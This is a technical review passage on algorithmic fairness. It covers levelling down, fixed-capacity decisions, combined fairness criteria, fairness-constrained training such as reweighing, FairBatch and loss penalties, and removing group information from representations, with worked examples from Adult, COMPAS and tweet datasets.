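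Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use "levelling down" to describe a correction that makes a better-off group worse off when this isn't necessary to help anyone else. Their example is a hypothetical system that predicts lung cancer risk and misses more future cases among black patients than among white patients. Hospitals could lower the threshold for black patients and find more of their cancers. But if the true positive rates still differ, a method that enforces equality will close the rest of the gap by missing more cancers among white patients, which helps no black patient.

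According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, levelling down happens because developers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies the criterion. Changing a decision reduces accuracy least when the model was unsure about it, and both groups have such cases. Changing some uncertain decisions in each group therefore reduces accuracy less than continuing to change decisions in the disadvantaged group until only confident ones remain. They ran an example from Fairlearn's guide on the Adult census data and found that enforcing either demographic parity or equal opportunity raised the rate for women and lowered it for men. That example corrects the model during training, so levelling down can also happen without moving thresholds.

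A developer cannot detect levelling down from the size of the gap alone, because the gap is the same whichever group's rate moved. The developer has to look at each group's rate before and after the correction. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equality. On the Adult data, raising the minimum positive rate brought women's rate up to the men's level without reducing the men's rate. The resulting models were usually less accurate than models that levelled down to the same gap.

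Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, prove that even the most accurate corrections make some measures worse. They compare the rule with the lowest expected cost of errors to the lowest-cost rule that satisfies a fairness criterion. If the rule can use group membership, enforcing demographic parity or equal opportunity never lowers the threshold for the group that was ahead and never raises it for the group that was behind. The equalised rate therefore falls or stays the same in the first group, and rises or stays the same in the second. Precision moves in the opposite direction, so the group that was behind gets more positive decisions but a smaller share of them are correct, which can hurt people if the decision is a loan they can't repay.

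The outcome is less predictable if the rule cannot use group membership. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for instance, bars lending decisions that explicitly depend on race or gender. The optimal fair rule then sets a higher threshold for people whose features are typical of the advantaged group and a lower one for people whose features are typical of the other group. Yang and colleagues use the term "masked candidates" for people whose features are typical of a group they don't belong to. If all the changed decisions are rejections of people who resemble the advantaged group, masked members of the disadvantaged group are rejected too. Both groups' rates fall, and the gap closes only because the advantaged group's rate falls further. Both rates can also rise.

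This makes spillover harder to predict when a decision rule cannot use group membership. When each group has its own threshold, a developer who knows which group is behind also knows which way its other rates will move. Without group membership, the rule may lower the true positive rate of the group whose positive rate the developer wanted to raise. Yang and colleagues derive these results for ideal rules based on the full distribution of the data, so limited samples would add further error.

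### When the number of places is fixed

The case against levelling down depends on the assumption that taking a positive decision away from one group does not benefit the other. This holds for a cancer test that can flag any number of patients, but not for a university with 20 places, where a place taken from one candidate can go to another.

*Resource-Constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024), which Mittelstadt and Russell co-wrote, examines this situation and accepts that a fixed capacity often makes it necessary to take places from the better-off group. Leaving places empty to achieve equality would still be levelling down. The paper also proves that with a fixed capacity, doing the most for the worst-off group leads to equality. If one group were still better off, the decision maker could move a place from it to the worst-off group and reduce the largest harm. The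 argument applies to both demographic parity and equal opportunity, because selecting more people from a group raises its positive rate and is expected to raise its true positive rate.

When the number of places is fixed, setting thresholds for demographic parity is easy. With places for 30% of applicants, the decision maker takes the top 30% of each group. For equal opportunity, the decision maker tries different true positive rates, finding the thresholds that produce each rate in every group, until the total number of people selected matches the capacity.

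The next table applies these procedures to the first example, assuming that A and B are the same size. The original rule then selects 38.3% of everyone, and the rows for a fixed total use the same percentage. Gaps are again A's rate minus B's, in percentage points.

| Criterion enforced | How the gap closes | Thresholds (A / B) | Gap in positive rates | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
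| None | | 1 / 1 | +23.5 | +15.0 |
| Equal opportunity | Lower B's threshold | 1 / 0.5 | +8.5 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity | Keep the total fixed | 1.27 / 0.77 | +10.5 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity | Raise A's threshold | 1.5 / 1 | +11.4 | 0 |
| Demographic parity | Lower B's threshold | 1 / 0.25 | 0 | −5.3 |
| Demographic parity | Keep the total fixed | 1.49 / 0.60 | 0 | −11.9 |
| Demographic parity | Raise A's threshold | 1.98 / 1 | 0 | −18.5 |

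In this example, enforcing equal opportunity reduces the gap in positive rates by at least half, whichever method the developer uses. Enforcing demographic parity reverses the gap in true positive rates under every method, and the reversal is more than three times as large under the worst method as under the best. If the number of places is fixed, the developer cannot choose the best method, because someone in A must lose a place for each one B gains.

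Goethals and colleagues also measured how much precision each criterion loses on six datasets, comparing a fair allocation with the model's default allocation at every selection rate from 1% to 100%. On the Adult data, demographic parity reduced precision by 2.5 points on average and equal opportunity by 0.9. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the reductions were 6.9 and 0.9 points. Equal opportunity reduced precision less on all six datasets, though by very little on two of them, because, they explain, it usually requires fewer swaps between people. But when they added noise to the disadvantaged group's features, the loss from equal opportunity grew faster than the loss from demographic parity, because equal opportunity then required the other group's true positive rate to fall as well.

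They also found that bias corrections may not hold when the number of available places changes. When they applied several standard bias mitigation methods to the Adult data and varied the selection rate, the gap in positive rates between groups changed widely. A model that came close to demographic parity at its default threshold could be far from it with more or fewer places.

### Enforcing several criteria at once

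If correcting one criterion worsens another, a developer can try to enforce both. Bargh and colleagues prove that informative decisions cannot exactly satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds when base rates differ. Small gaps in each may still be achievable. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) allows gaps of up to 5 points simultaneously in the positive rate, true positive rate, false positive rate and precision.

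The method first chooses true and false positive rates for each group, then looks for decisions that produce them. A group can reach any point on or below its ROC curve by combining thresholds with coin tosses. Limits on the gaps between groups in positive rates, true positive rates and false positive rates are linear in the chosen rates, so a computer can quickly find the most accurate combination. Precision is a ratio, so the method tries a series of target values for it and solves the linear problem for each. To reach the chosen rates, it randomises some decisions while changing as few as possible, about 6% in the COMPAS data and 3% in ACSIncome, a dataset of US census records on income.

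The experiments also show spillover directly, because Jiang and Dobriban compared their method with one by Xian and Zhao that enforces demographic parity or equalised odds alone. The table gives averages over 50 random splits of the data. Gaps are absolute differences in percentage points. For the five groups in ACSIncome, the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest rates.

| Data and criteria enforced | Accuracy | Positive rate gap | TPR gap | FPR gap | Precision gap |
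|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, none | 68% | 28 | 27 | 19 | 7 |
| COMPAS, demographic parity | 67% | 6 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| COMPAS, equalised odds | 67% | 10 | 9 | 4 | 14 |
| COMPAS, all four | 61% | 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| ACSIncome, none | 79% | 25 | 24 | 9 | 23 |
| ACSIncome, demographic parity | 78% | 6 | 7 | 9 | 35 |
| ACSIncome, equalised odds | 78% | 12 | 6 | 6 | 33 |
| ACSIncome, all four | 69% | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

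Enforcing demographic parity alone cut the gap in true positive rates from 27 points to 4 on COMPAS and from 24 to 7 on ACSIncome. On COMPAS, it left a smaller gap than enforcing equalised odds did. However, individual splits varied by 3 to 4 points, and the equalised-odds correction missed its 5-point target on the test data. Because the gaps are absolute values, we can't tell whether the group with the higher rate had changed.

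Spillover probably helped so much on COMPAS because most of the violation of demographic parity was also a violation of equalised odds, so correcting one removed much of the other. With Defrance and De Bie's base rates of 43% and 54%, differences in true and false positive rates account for about 23 of the 28 points in the original positive rate gap, and the difference in base rates contributes little.

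The table also shows that the additional criterion lowers accuracy. On COMPAS, demographic parity alone brought three of the four gaps close to the target and lowered accuracy by one point, but it doubled the gap in precision. Bringing all four gaps close to the target lowered accuracy by seven points on COMPAS and ten on ACSIncome. A better algorithm could hardly avoid this loss, because even an ideal correction with access to the test labels reached only 62% accuracy on COMPAS and 69% on ACSIncome.

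In a second experiment on ACSIncome, Jiang and Dobriban enforced equal opportunity, first alone and then with other criteria, using a tolerance of 10 points. Alone, it reduced the gap in positive rates from 24 points to 15 with no loss of accuracy. Enforcing it together with equal precision and an equal false omission rate (the share of negative decisions that are wrong) doubled the gap from 24 points to 48 and reduced accuracy from 78% to 57%.

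The added criteria explain the reversal. A group's base rate equals its correct positive decisions plus its wrong negative ones, as shares of the group. If precision and the false omission rate are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives:

gap in positive rates = difference in base rates / (precision − false omission rate)

The denominator is at most 1, so the gap in positive rates is at least as large as the difference in base rates. As the decisions become less informative, the denominator shrinks and the gap grows. The experiment achieved only approximate equality, but its result fits this pattern. Whether enforcing equal opportunity helps demographic parity can therefore depend on what else the developer enforces.

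### Whether the thresholds work on new data

All of these calculations assume that the thresholds produce the intended rates when applied to new people. Narla tested this with ThresholdOptimizer in eight evaluations, covering criminal justice, income, law school, consumer and agricultural lending, healthcare, education and a benchmark collection. The study enforced demographic parity and equalised odds in separate runs and measured each mainly on its own target. In the law school data, for example, enforcing demographic parity cut one model's gap in positive rates from 35.1 points to 3.0, and enforcing equalised odds cut its equalised-odds gap from 52.8 to 0.7. Most of the results therefore show whether each constraint reached its own target, not how it affected the other criterion.

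The income data are an exception, because Narla also reports how enforcing equalised odds changed positive rates there. In one model, five racial groups started with positive rates below 80% of the rate for white people. After the correction, four of the five were above 80% and the other was just below it. The ratio for black people rose from 0.72 to 0.83. Enforcing equalised odds brought these groups closer to demographic parity with white people.

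Demographic parity was often harder to reach than the theory suggests. In 14 combinations of model and dataset, the original gap in positive rates was above 20 points, and the correction reduced it in only nine. Four of the five failures came from very small groups. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and a single changed decision in such a group can determine the whole gap. When groups of fewer than 30 people were excluded, the correction succeeded in 13 of the 14 cases. These cases include the same law school data twice, and without the duplicates it succeeded in 10 of 11 or 11 of 12, depending on which version is kept. This shows that the correction works for the larger groups, but not whether it helps or harms people in the smallest ones.

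The last failure involved a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, that predicted students' results. Narla had set the thresholds on the same records used to train the model. The forest had memorised those records, so its scores on them were a poor guide to its scores for new students, and the gap grew from 23.5 points to 36.3. With thresholds set on separate records, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

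Models that were already nearly fair gained little. In four cases the original gap was below 5 points, and the correction widened it in three of them, by 0.1 to 2.2 points. This is partly because Narla's correction, besides enforcing a fairness criterion, used ThresholdOptimizer to replace the models' preset threshold with ones chosen to maximize balanced accuracy, which gives rare outcomes more weight. One consumer-loan model went from predicting default for under 4% of borrowers to predicting it for about 40% in every income group, although only 20% actually defaulted.

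*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) shows how much this change of objective can matter. Threshold optimisation reduced accuracy in the worst-off group by 13.3 points on average, but balanced accuracy by only 3.2. Much of the apparent loss came from moving to a different threshold. Measurements of spillover have the same problem, because moving everyone's threshold changes every group's true and false positive rates even without a fairness constraint. To isolate the constraint's effect on the other criterion's gap, a study would have to compare the corrected model with an uncorrected one that optimises the same objective.

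## Training objectives that equalise positive rates or true positive rates

A developer can build the fairness criterion into training instead of adjusting a finished model's thresholds. The trained model can then make decisions without using a person's group. But training controls the gap between groups less directly than adjusting thresholds does, and only on the training data.

### A criterion as a constraint on averages

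Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, write both kinds of criterion as constraints on average decisions, where a positive decision counts as 1 and a negative one as 0. Demographic parity requires, for every group a:

average decision in group a = average decision overall

Equalised odds requires, for every group a and every label y:

average decision in group a among people with label y = average decision among everyone with label y

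Equal opportunity applies the equalised odds constraint only to examples with positive labels. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (2025) describes demographic parity and equalised odds as differing only in that equalised odds conditions on the true label.

The developer then wants the classifier with the fewest errors that meets the constraints within a small tolerance. Most training software can't handle such constraints, but it can usually give some examples more weight than others. Agarwal and colleagues therefore reduce the problem to a series of reweighted ones:

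1. Train a classifier.
2. Measure how far it violates each constraint on the training data.
3. Raise the cost of a positive decision where the average decision is too high, and lower it where the average is too low.
4. Train again with the new costs, and repeat until further changes would gain almost nothing.

The final classifier picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each decision. With only two groups, a developer can instead try a grid of cost adjustments and keep the best single classifier.

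The mortgage data of Bargh and colleagues show how the two criteria change each example's weight, which is the difference in loss between the wrong decision and the right one. Suppose a wrong decision normally has a loss of 1, and the algorithm lowers the loss for accepting young workers by 0.3. Under demographic parity, this reduction applies to all young workers. The adjustments must average zero and there are three times as many experienced workers, so the loss for accepting an experienced worker rises by 0.1. Under equal opportunity, the reduction applies only to young workers who repaid. Ten times as many experienced workers repaid, so the loss for accepting one of them rises by 0.03. The last column shows a method discussed below.

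| Applicants | Number | Weight, demographic parity | Weight, equal opportunity | Weight, reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, repaid | 2,000 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Experienced, did not repay | 4,000 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| Young, repaid | 200 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 2.75 |
| Young, did not repay | 1,800 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

Demographic parity weighting reduces the training penalty for false positives among young workers, which raises both their true and false positive rates. Equal opportunity weighting leaves the weight at 1 for everyone who did not repay. False positives among young workers will probably still rise, raising the group's overall positive rate, because the model cannot perfectly separate repayers from non-repayers and so accepts more young workers who resemble repayers.

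Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. It generally matched or beat the older methods they compared it with, and most methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. But they plotted each correction only against the criterion it enforced, so the experiments don't show whether enforcing one criterion improves the other.

### Weights by group and label

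The last column of the table comes from reweighing, an older method that Kamiran and Calders published in 2012. It weights each combination of group and label by the frequency it would have if the two were independent, divided by its actual frequency, as *Fair Machine Learning under Limited Demographically Labeled Data* (2021) explains. In the reweighted mortgage data, both groups have a base rate of 27.5%.

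Kamiran and Calders meant reweighing to produce demographic parity. Agarwal and colleagues point out that their own grid search can produce the reweighing weights when it enforces equalised odds, but not when it enforces demographic parity. This is because reweighing, as the table shows, leaves the total weight of those who repaid at 2,200 and only moves weight between groups within the same label, as the equalised-odds constraints do.

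Reweighing should therefore also reduce the gap in true positive rates. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) provides a test using AdaBoost, which combines many very simple decision trees. On Adult, reweighing cut the true positive rate gap between men and women from 18.5 points to 11.5 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. The gap fell from 9.7 to 5.7 points on German Credit, a small dataset of loan applicants, and from 18.8 to 17.9 on COMPAS, but both changes are smaller than the typical variation between random splits of the data.

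The weights have to depend on the label to have this effect. *Balancing out Bias* compares several weighting schemes for predicting people's occupations from short biographies. Giving men and women equal total weight barely changed the gap in true positive rates, from 16.0 points to 15.6. Giving them equal weight within each occupation reduced it to 9.7. A third scheme also gave every occupation the same weight, which reduced the gap to 7.4 but lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 74.7%.

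These weights stay fixed during training, whereas *FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) adjusts them as the model learns. Models usually train on small random batches of examples, and FairBatch changes how often each combination of group and label appears in them. For equal opportunity, it compares the two groups' error rates among people with positive labels after each pass through the data, then draws more examples from the group with the higher rate.

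If all four combinations of group and label are equally common, FairBatch's objective for demographic parity is to make each group's error rate the same for positive and negative labels, which gives both groups a positive rate of 50%. One group could then have an error rate of 10% for both labels and the other 30%. Demographic parity would hold exactly, but the true positive rates would be 90% and 70%, and the objective would do nothing to reduce that gap.

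### Penalising differences in loss

Another approach adds a penalty for the gap between groups to the quantity that training minimises. The gap is hard to minimise directly because, as *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) explains, a decision jumps from 0 to 1 when the score crosses the threshold, so the positive rate has no useful slope for the training algorithm to follow. Developers therefore usually replace decisions with predicted probabilities. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), for example, penalises the difference between groups in average predicted probability for demographic parity, and the same differences within each true label for equalised odds.

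Equal average probabilities don't guarantee equal rates. If half of one group scores 0.9 and half scores 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 is 50%. If 80% of another group scores 0.6 and the rest 0.1, the average is also 0.5 but the positive rate is 80%.

Shen and colleagues use the training loss itself. Their models minimise cross-entropy, which for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It is near zero when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Their objective is:

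loss = L + λ × sum over labels y and groups a of |L(y, a) − L(y)|

L is the average cross-entropy over all examples, L(y) is the average over examples with label y, and L(y, a) is the average over those that also belong to group a. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With two groups, the penalty for each label equals λ times the difference between the groups' losses, because L(y) lies between them.

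For people with positive labels, the link to the true positive rate takes three steps:

1. The loss L(1, a) is the average of −log p, where p is the predicted probability of a positive label.
2. This average is roughly −log TPR for group a, if we treat p as the chance that the person gets a positive decision.
3. The difference between the two groups' losses is then roughly the logarithm of the ratio of their true positive rates, which is zero when the rates are equal.

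The second step is the loosest. Suppose everyone with a positive label in one group gets a probability of 0.6, while in the other group 80% get 0.9 and 20% get 0.12. Both groups have an average loss of 0.51, so there is no penalty, but at a threshold of 0.5 the true positive rates are 100% and 80%. A few confident mistakes can greatly raise the average of a logarithm, whereas each missed person lowers the true positive rate by the same amount. Because of the third step, the penalty depends on the ratio of the rates, so it is the same for 90% and 45% as for 2% and 1%.

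With two classes, the sum covers both labels, so the full loss targets equalised odds. Without the terms for negative labels, it would target only equal opportunity.

The penalty also reweights the training examples. Ordinary training multiplies each subset's average loss by the subset's share of the batch. The penalty adds λ to this multiplier for the group with the higher loss and subtracts λ for the other group. If the higher-loss subset makes up 10% of the batch and the lower-loss one 40%, a λ of 0.05 changes the multipliers to 15% and 35%. Each example in the higher-loss subset then counts 1.5 times as much as before, and each example in the lower-loss subset 0.875 times. If the second group's loss becomes the higher one, the penalty adds λ to that group's multiplier and subtracts it from the first group's.

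If λ is larger than the better-off subset's share of the batch, that subset's multiplier becomes negative. Training then rewards the model for getting that subset wrong, which is a clear case of levelling down.

### The tweet experiment

Shen and colleagues tested the loss on predicting whether a tweet is happy or sad, using tweets whose language resembles either African American English (AAE) or Standard American English (SAE). The 100,000 training tweets are deliberately skewed, with 40% happy AAE, 10% happy SAE, 10% sad AAE and 40% sad SAE, so a model can do well in training by using dialect to predict mood. The 8,000 test tweets contain equal numbers of all four combinations, so dialect doesn't predict mood there.

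Every model consists of two layers trained on the same representations from DeepMoji, a text model trained on 1.2 billion tweets. The table gives averages over ten runs. The gap is the root mean square of the gaps for happy and sad tweets, in percentage points.

| Training method | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 72.1% | 40.2 |
| Null-space projection | 72.8% | 36.8 |
| Adversarial training | 74.5% | 30.6 |
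| Equal opportunity as a constraint | 75.2% | 15.9 |
| FairBatch | 75.8% | 15.4 |
| Dropping examples to balance the data | 76.2% | 15.0 |
| Reweighting by group and label | 76.2% | 14.7 |
| Direct loss | 75.0% | 10.8 |

Null-space projection and adversarial training, which are meant to remove information about the group from the representation, reduced the gap least. The methods that compare groups within a label reduced it much more. Reweighting also gives the training data the same mix as the test data, which probably explains much of its success and its higher accuracy.

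The ranking is less certain than it appears from the table. On the same task, *Balancing out Bias*, which shares three authors with this work, reports a gap of 31.0 points without correction, 21.5 with reweighting and 18.5 with an ensemble of adversaries like the one in the table. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that both null-space projection and adversarial training later gave better results with more tuning.

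The experiment didn't measure positive rates, but the rate equation limits the gap between the groups' positive rates. Both groups in the test set have a base rate of 50%, so the base-rate part of the equation is zero. The gap is then the average of the signed gaps in true and false positive rates, which can't exceed the root mean square in the table. The direct loss therefore brought the model within 10.8 points of demographic parity.

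This holds only because the base rates in the test set are equal. In the training data, 80% of AAE tweets and 20% of SAE tweets are happy. An accuracy of 75% on the balanced test set means the true positive rate is about 50 points above the false positive rate. If a model with those rates met equalised odds exactly and then classified tweets in the training proportions, its positive rates would still differ by about 30 points, which is the 60% difference in base rates multiplied by 50 points. The experiment is good evidence that the loss reduces differences within a label, but it provides little evidence about demographic parity where base rates differ.

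### The occupation experiment

The second task uses the biographies mentioned above, with 28 occupations and 257,000 training examples. The direct loss reduced the gap between men and women across all the occupations from 16.7 points to 12.8, but FairBatch reduced it to 10.8 and reweighting to 8.6. Reweighting lowered accuracy by 6 points, while the direct loss and FairBatch each lowered it by less than 1. Adversarial training left the gap almost unchanged, at 16.8.

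Shen and colleagues also tried each half of their penalty separately. When they only raised the weight of worse-off subsets, the gap fell to 9.0 points, smaller than with the full loss, but accuracy was lower. When they only lowered the weight of better-off subsets, the gap widened to 19.2 points and accuracy fell by more than 5 points. Negative multipliers may be part of the reason, because with 28 occupations many subsets are a tiny share of each batch. On the tweets, the full loss worked better than either half.

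### Why true positive rates are harder to equalise

A constraint on positive rates uses everyone in a group, but a constraint on true positive rates uses only those with positive labels. The mortgage data contain 2,000 young workers, of whom 200 repaid. At the original classifier's rates, the sampling error is about 1 percentage point for their positive rate and 3 percentage points for their true positive rate. Agarwal and colleagues prove similar guarantees. For demographic parity, the possible violation on new data shrinks as each group grows, while for equalised odds it shrinks as the number of people in each group who share a label grows.

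Small batches make this worse. A random batch of 64 mortgage applicants contains on average 16 young workers, of whom fewer than two repaid, and about one batch in five contains no young workers who repaid. A penalty on the true positive rate then relies on almost no examples from this group, unless the developer draws batches by group and label, as FairBatch does.

Both rates move in steps, but the steps are larger for the true positive rate. One changed decision moves the young workers' positive rate by 0.05 points and can move their true positive rate by 0.5 points. Smooth substitutes such as cross-entropy remove the steps but introduce the inaccuracies described above. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) uses such substitutes for an equal opportunity constraint that limits each group's false negative rate to 110% of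 the overall rate.

Some models can be trained without substitutes for the fairness criteria. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming* (van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović, 2023) presents a systematic search for the most accurate small decision tree that meets either criterion on the training data. The search avoids approximating the criterion, but sampling error remains, so the tree may not meet the criterion on new data.

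Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018), working at Google, call equal opportunity "a harder and more fragile fairness goal" in *Proxy Fairness*. The alternative they tested requires each group's positive rate to match its base rate. They adjusted the scores of a finished model on the Adult dataset and measured how far each group's true positive rate was from the overall rate. For men and women, the average distance fell to 0.1 points on the training data and 0.4 on new data. For five racial groups, some of them small, it fell from 6.1 points to 0.6 on the training data but only from 8.7 to 4.7 on new data. The alternative goal was also met less closely on new data for race, with an error of 2.1 points compared with none in training. Small groups therefore cause problems under both goals, though more so under equal opportunity.

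Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, study the same failure in neural networks. On COMPAS, every method they tested had larger gaps on new data than in training, especially with few training examples. With some corrections, this difference was twice as large as with ordinary training. Their theoretical limit for demographic parity depends on the sizes of the groups, and the one for equalised odds depends on the size of the smallest combination of group and label. For a model with a demographic parity penalty, drawing half of each batch from each sex reduced the demographic parity gap on new data from 2.6 points to 0.3 with 2,500 training examples, but only from 5.6 to 4.2 with 250.

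A strict constraint can also produce a useless classifier. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) warns that this risk grows as the dataset behind a constraint gets smaller. Asiaee and Aryan's results seem to include two cases. With an equal opportunity constraint, the reductions approach had a gap of exactly zero in all ten splits of Adult and German Credit. Its accuracy was 76.1% on Adult and 70.0% on German Credit, the same as giving everyone the more common label, which trivially satisfies both criteria.

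### Recent methods and the two gaps

Recent papers often report gaps in both positive rates and true positive rates, but few isolate the effect of one criterion on the other. Asiaee and Aryan's method, FairProj, adjusts the weights in each round of boosting. For equal opportunity, it balances the total weight of positive examples between groups, and for demographic parity, it balances the groups' total weight regardless of label. On the Adult dataset, the equal opportunity version cut the true positive rate gap from 18.5 points to between 2.9 and 4.3, and accuracy fell from 85.4% to about 81%. They tested the demographic parity version separately, on positive rates, and found that it needed tighter limits to achieve its largest reductions.

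*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) measures the equalised-odds and demographic parity gaps on the same models. On COMPAS, its method tied for the smallest equalised-odds gap, and its demographic parity gap was close to that of a reference method with an unrealistic advantage. Its accuracy was within 0.3 points of the best. Low gaps on both criteria are plausible for COMPAS, where the two violations largely overlap. On Adult, the method improved the demographic parity measure by about 50% and lost about 1% of accuracy.

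Adult is a harder case because men's and women's base rates differ by 19.5 points, according to *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* (2026). A classifier that met equalised odds on these data, with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10% for both groups, would still have positive rates almost 10 points apart. Training for demographic parity can reverse the gap in true positive rates, as it did in Rivas and Frank's small neural network.

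## Why removing group information from a representation aims at demographic parity

In a typical neural network, an encoder turns a person's features into a representation, and a final layer computes a score from it. The training penalties in the previous section compare the groups' predictions or losses. Other methods change the representation so that a person's group can't be predicted from it. The final layer then has no group information it could use to score the groups differently.

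This reasoning is correct for demographic parity but incomplete for equal opportunity, which compares only people who merit a positive decision. A method that doesn't use the true label can't identify those people.

### How the methods remove group information

Adversarial removal trains a second classifier, the adversary, to predict the group from the representation. Zhao and colleagues describe the usual objective as:

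loss = prediction loss − λ × adversary's loss

Training adjusts the encoder and the final layer to minimize this quantity, and the adversary to minimize its own loss. The encoder therefore learns to keep information that predicts the label and discard information that helps the adversary. The weight λ controls how much accuracy is lost in doing so.

Iterative null-space projection (INLP) works on a representation that has already been trained. It trains a linear classifier to predict the group, which identifies a direction along which the groups differ, and then gives everyone the same value along that direction. It repeats these steps on the resulting representation until a linear classifier can predict the group no better than by guessing.

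LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) replaces this loop with a single calculation. If each component of a representation has the same average in every group, a linear classifier trained to predict the group does no better with the representation than without it. With two groups, LEACE rescales the representation so that its directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, removes the one direction that separates the groups' averages, and undoes the rescaling. Of all linear erasures, this one changes the representation least, as measured by average squared distance.

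Distribution matching compares the groups' whole distributions instead of their averages. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs a function k that scores how similar two representations are:

MMD² = average k within group 0 + average k within group 1 − 2 × average k between the groups

With a suitable k, the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Fair normalising flows instead train an invertible network for each group, which makes it possible to calculate the distribution of each group's representations, and then bring the distributions together. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues, 2025) notes that these flows need each person's group when the decision is made, as group-specific thresholds do.

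In their basic forms, all these methods remove group information using only the representations and group membership. Adversarial removal and distribution matching often use the true label too, but only in the prediction loss, to keep the representation useful.

### What a later classifier can still find

A removal method may fail even when its own test suggests success. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a text model to predict whether a tweet is happy or sad, and an adversary to predict from the model's representations whether the tweet's language resembled African American or Standard American English. By the end of training, the adversary was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, on the same representations. The new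 classifier was right 56% of the time, compared with 64.5% without any attempt at removal. On tweets that the encoder had never seen, it was right 59.7% of the time.

Three other combinations of task and attribute gave the same pattern, with the new classifier reaching 57% to 63%. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the earlier 56% to 54.8%, but with ten the model could not learn its main task. An adversary's failure to predict the attribute therefore shows only that the encoder has learned to prevent that particular adversary from predicting it.

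Linear erasure can also leave group information that a nonlinear classifier can recover. Suppose a representation has two components, each either +1 or −1. The components always match in group A and always differ in group B, and within each group both possible pairs are equally common. Each component then averages zero in both groups, so INLP and LEACE have nothing to remove. But a classifier that multiplies the two components can identify everyone's group.

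Even a linear final layer can violate demographic parity here. If it accepts people whose components add up to more than 1, it accepts half of group A and nobody in group B. Equal averages don't guarantee equal positive rates, and penalties on average predictions have the same limitation.

Sinigaglia and colleagues prove that if the groups' averages match, the best logistic regression for predicting the group ignores the representation. A logistic regression that predicts repayment could still learn the rule above if the people that rule accepts are the ones who repay. After they applied a method that matches the averages and variances to the Adult census data, a logistic regression could recover a person's sex with 51.7% accuracy and a deep network with 57.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

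The difference was much larger on chest X-rays. In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) measured the remaining group information using probes, which are classifiers trained to recover the group from a finished representation. A probe's AUROC is the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best probe recovered patients' sex with an AUROC of 0.96 both before and after LEACE. When Parikh and colleagues applied LEACE to random non-linear features of the representation, linear probes fell to near chance, but non-linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.91. They do not regard these tests, which were exploratory and used a single training run, as proof that the methods fail in general.

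### What perfect removal would guarantee

Suppose a method does remove everything, so that the representation Z has the same distribution in every group. This is marginal invariance, and it gives demographic parity in three steps:

1. The final layer and its threshold divide all possible representations into those that get the positive decision, a set R, and those that do not.
2. If neither uses group membership, the positive rate of group a is P(Z in R | A = a).
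3. Z has the same distribution in every group, so this probability is the same in every group.

The proof holds for any set R, so it holds for any later classifier. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (Kairouz, Liao and colleagues, 2019) uses this property to design representations that a data owner can publish before anyone knows what others will predict from them.

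The same argument works among people who share a label. If Z has the same distribution in every group among people with positive labels, then the true positive rate, P(Z in R | Y = 1, A = a), is equal across groups, so equal opportunity holds. If the distributions also match among people with negative labels, the false positive rates are equal too, so class-conditional invariance gives equalised odds.

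Partial removal gives a partial guarantee. Anyone can turn a classifier into a guess about group membership by guessing group 0 for every positive decision and group 1 for every negative one. If the two groups are equally common, the guess is right with probability:

accuracy = 1/2 × (1 + positive rate of group 0 − positive rate of group 1)

If no classifier can recover the group from a representation with more than 55% accuracy, no decision rule that uses the representation can have a gap above 10 points between the groups' positive rates. Elazar and Goldberg recovered the group with 56% accuracy from representations meant to exclude group information, so someone could build a decision rule with a 12-point gap from them. To limit the gap in true positive rates, a developer would have to test how well classifiers recover the group only among people with positive labels.

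### Why the label has to enter the removal

When base rates differ between groups, marginal invariance requires the representation to lose information about the label. Among the mortgage applicants of Bargh and colleagues, 9% of those who repaid were young, compared with 31% of those who did not. A representation that contained only whether the applicant would repay would therefore still reveal something about age. Removing that information makes it harder to distinguish applicants who would repay from those who would not.

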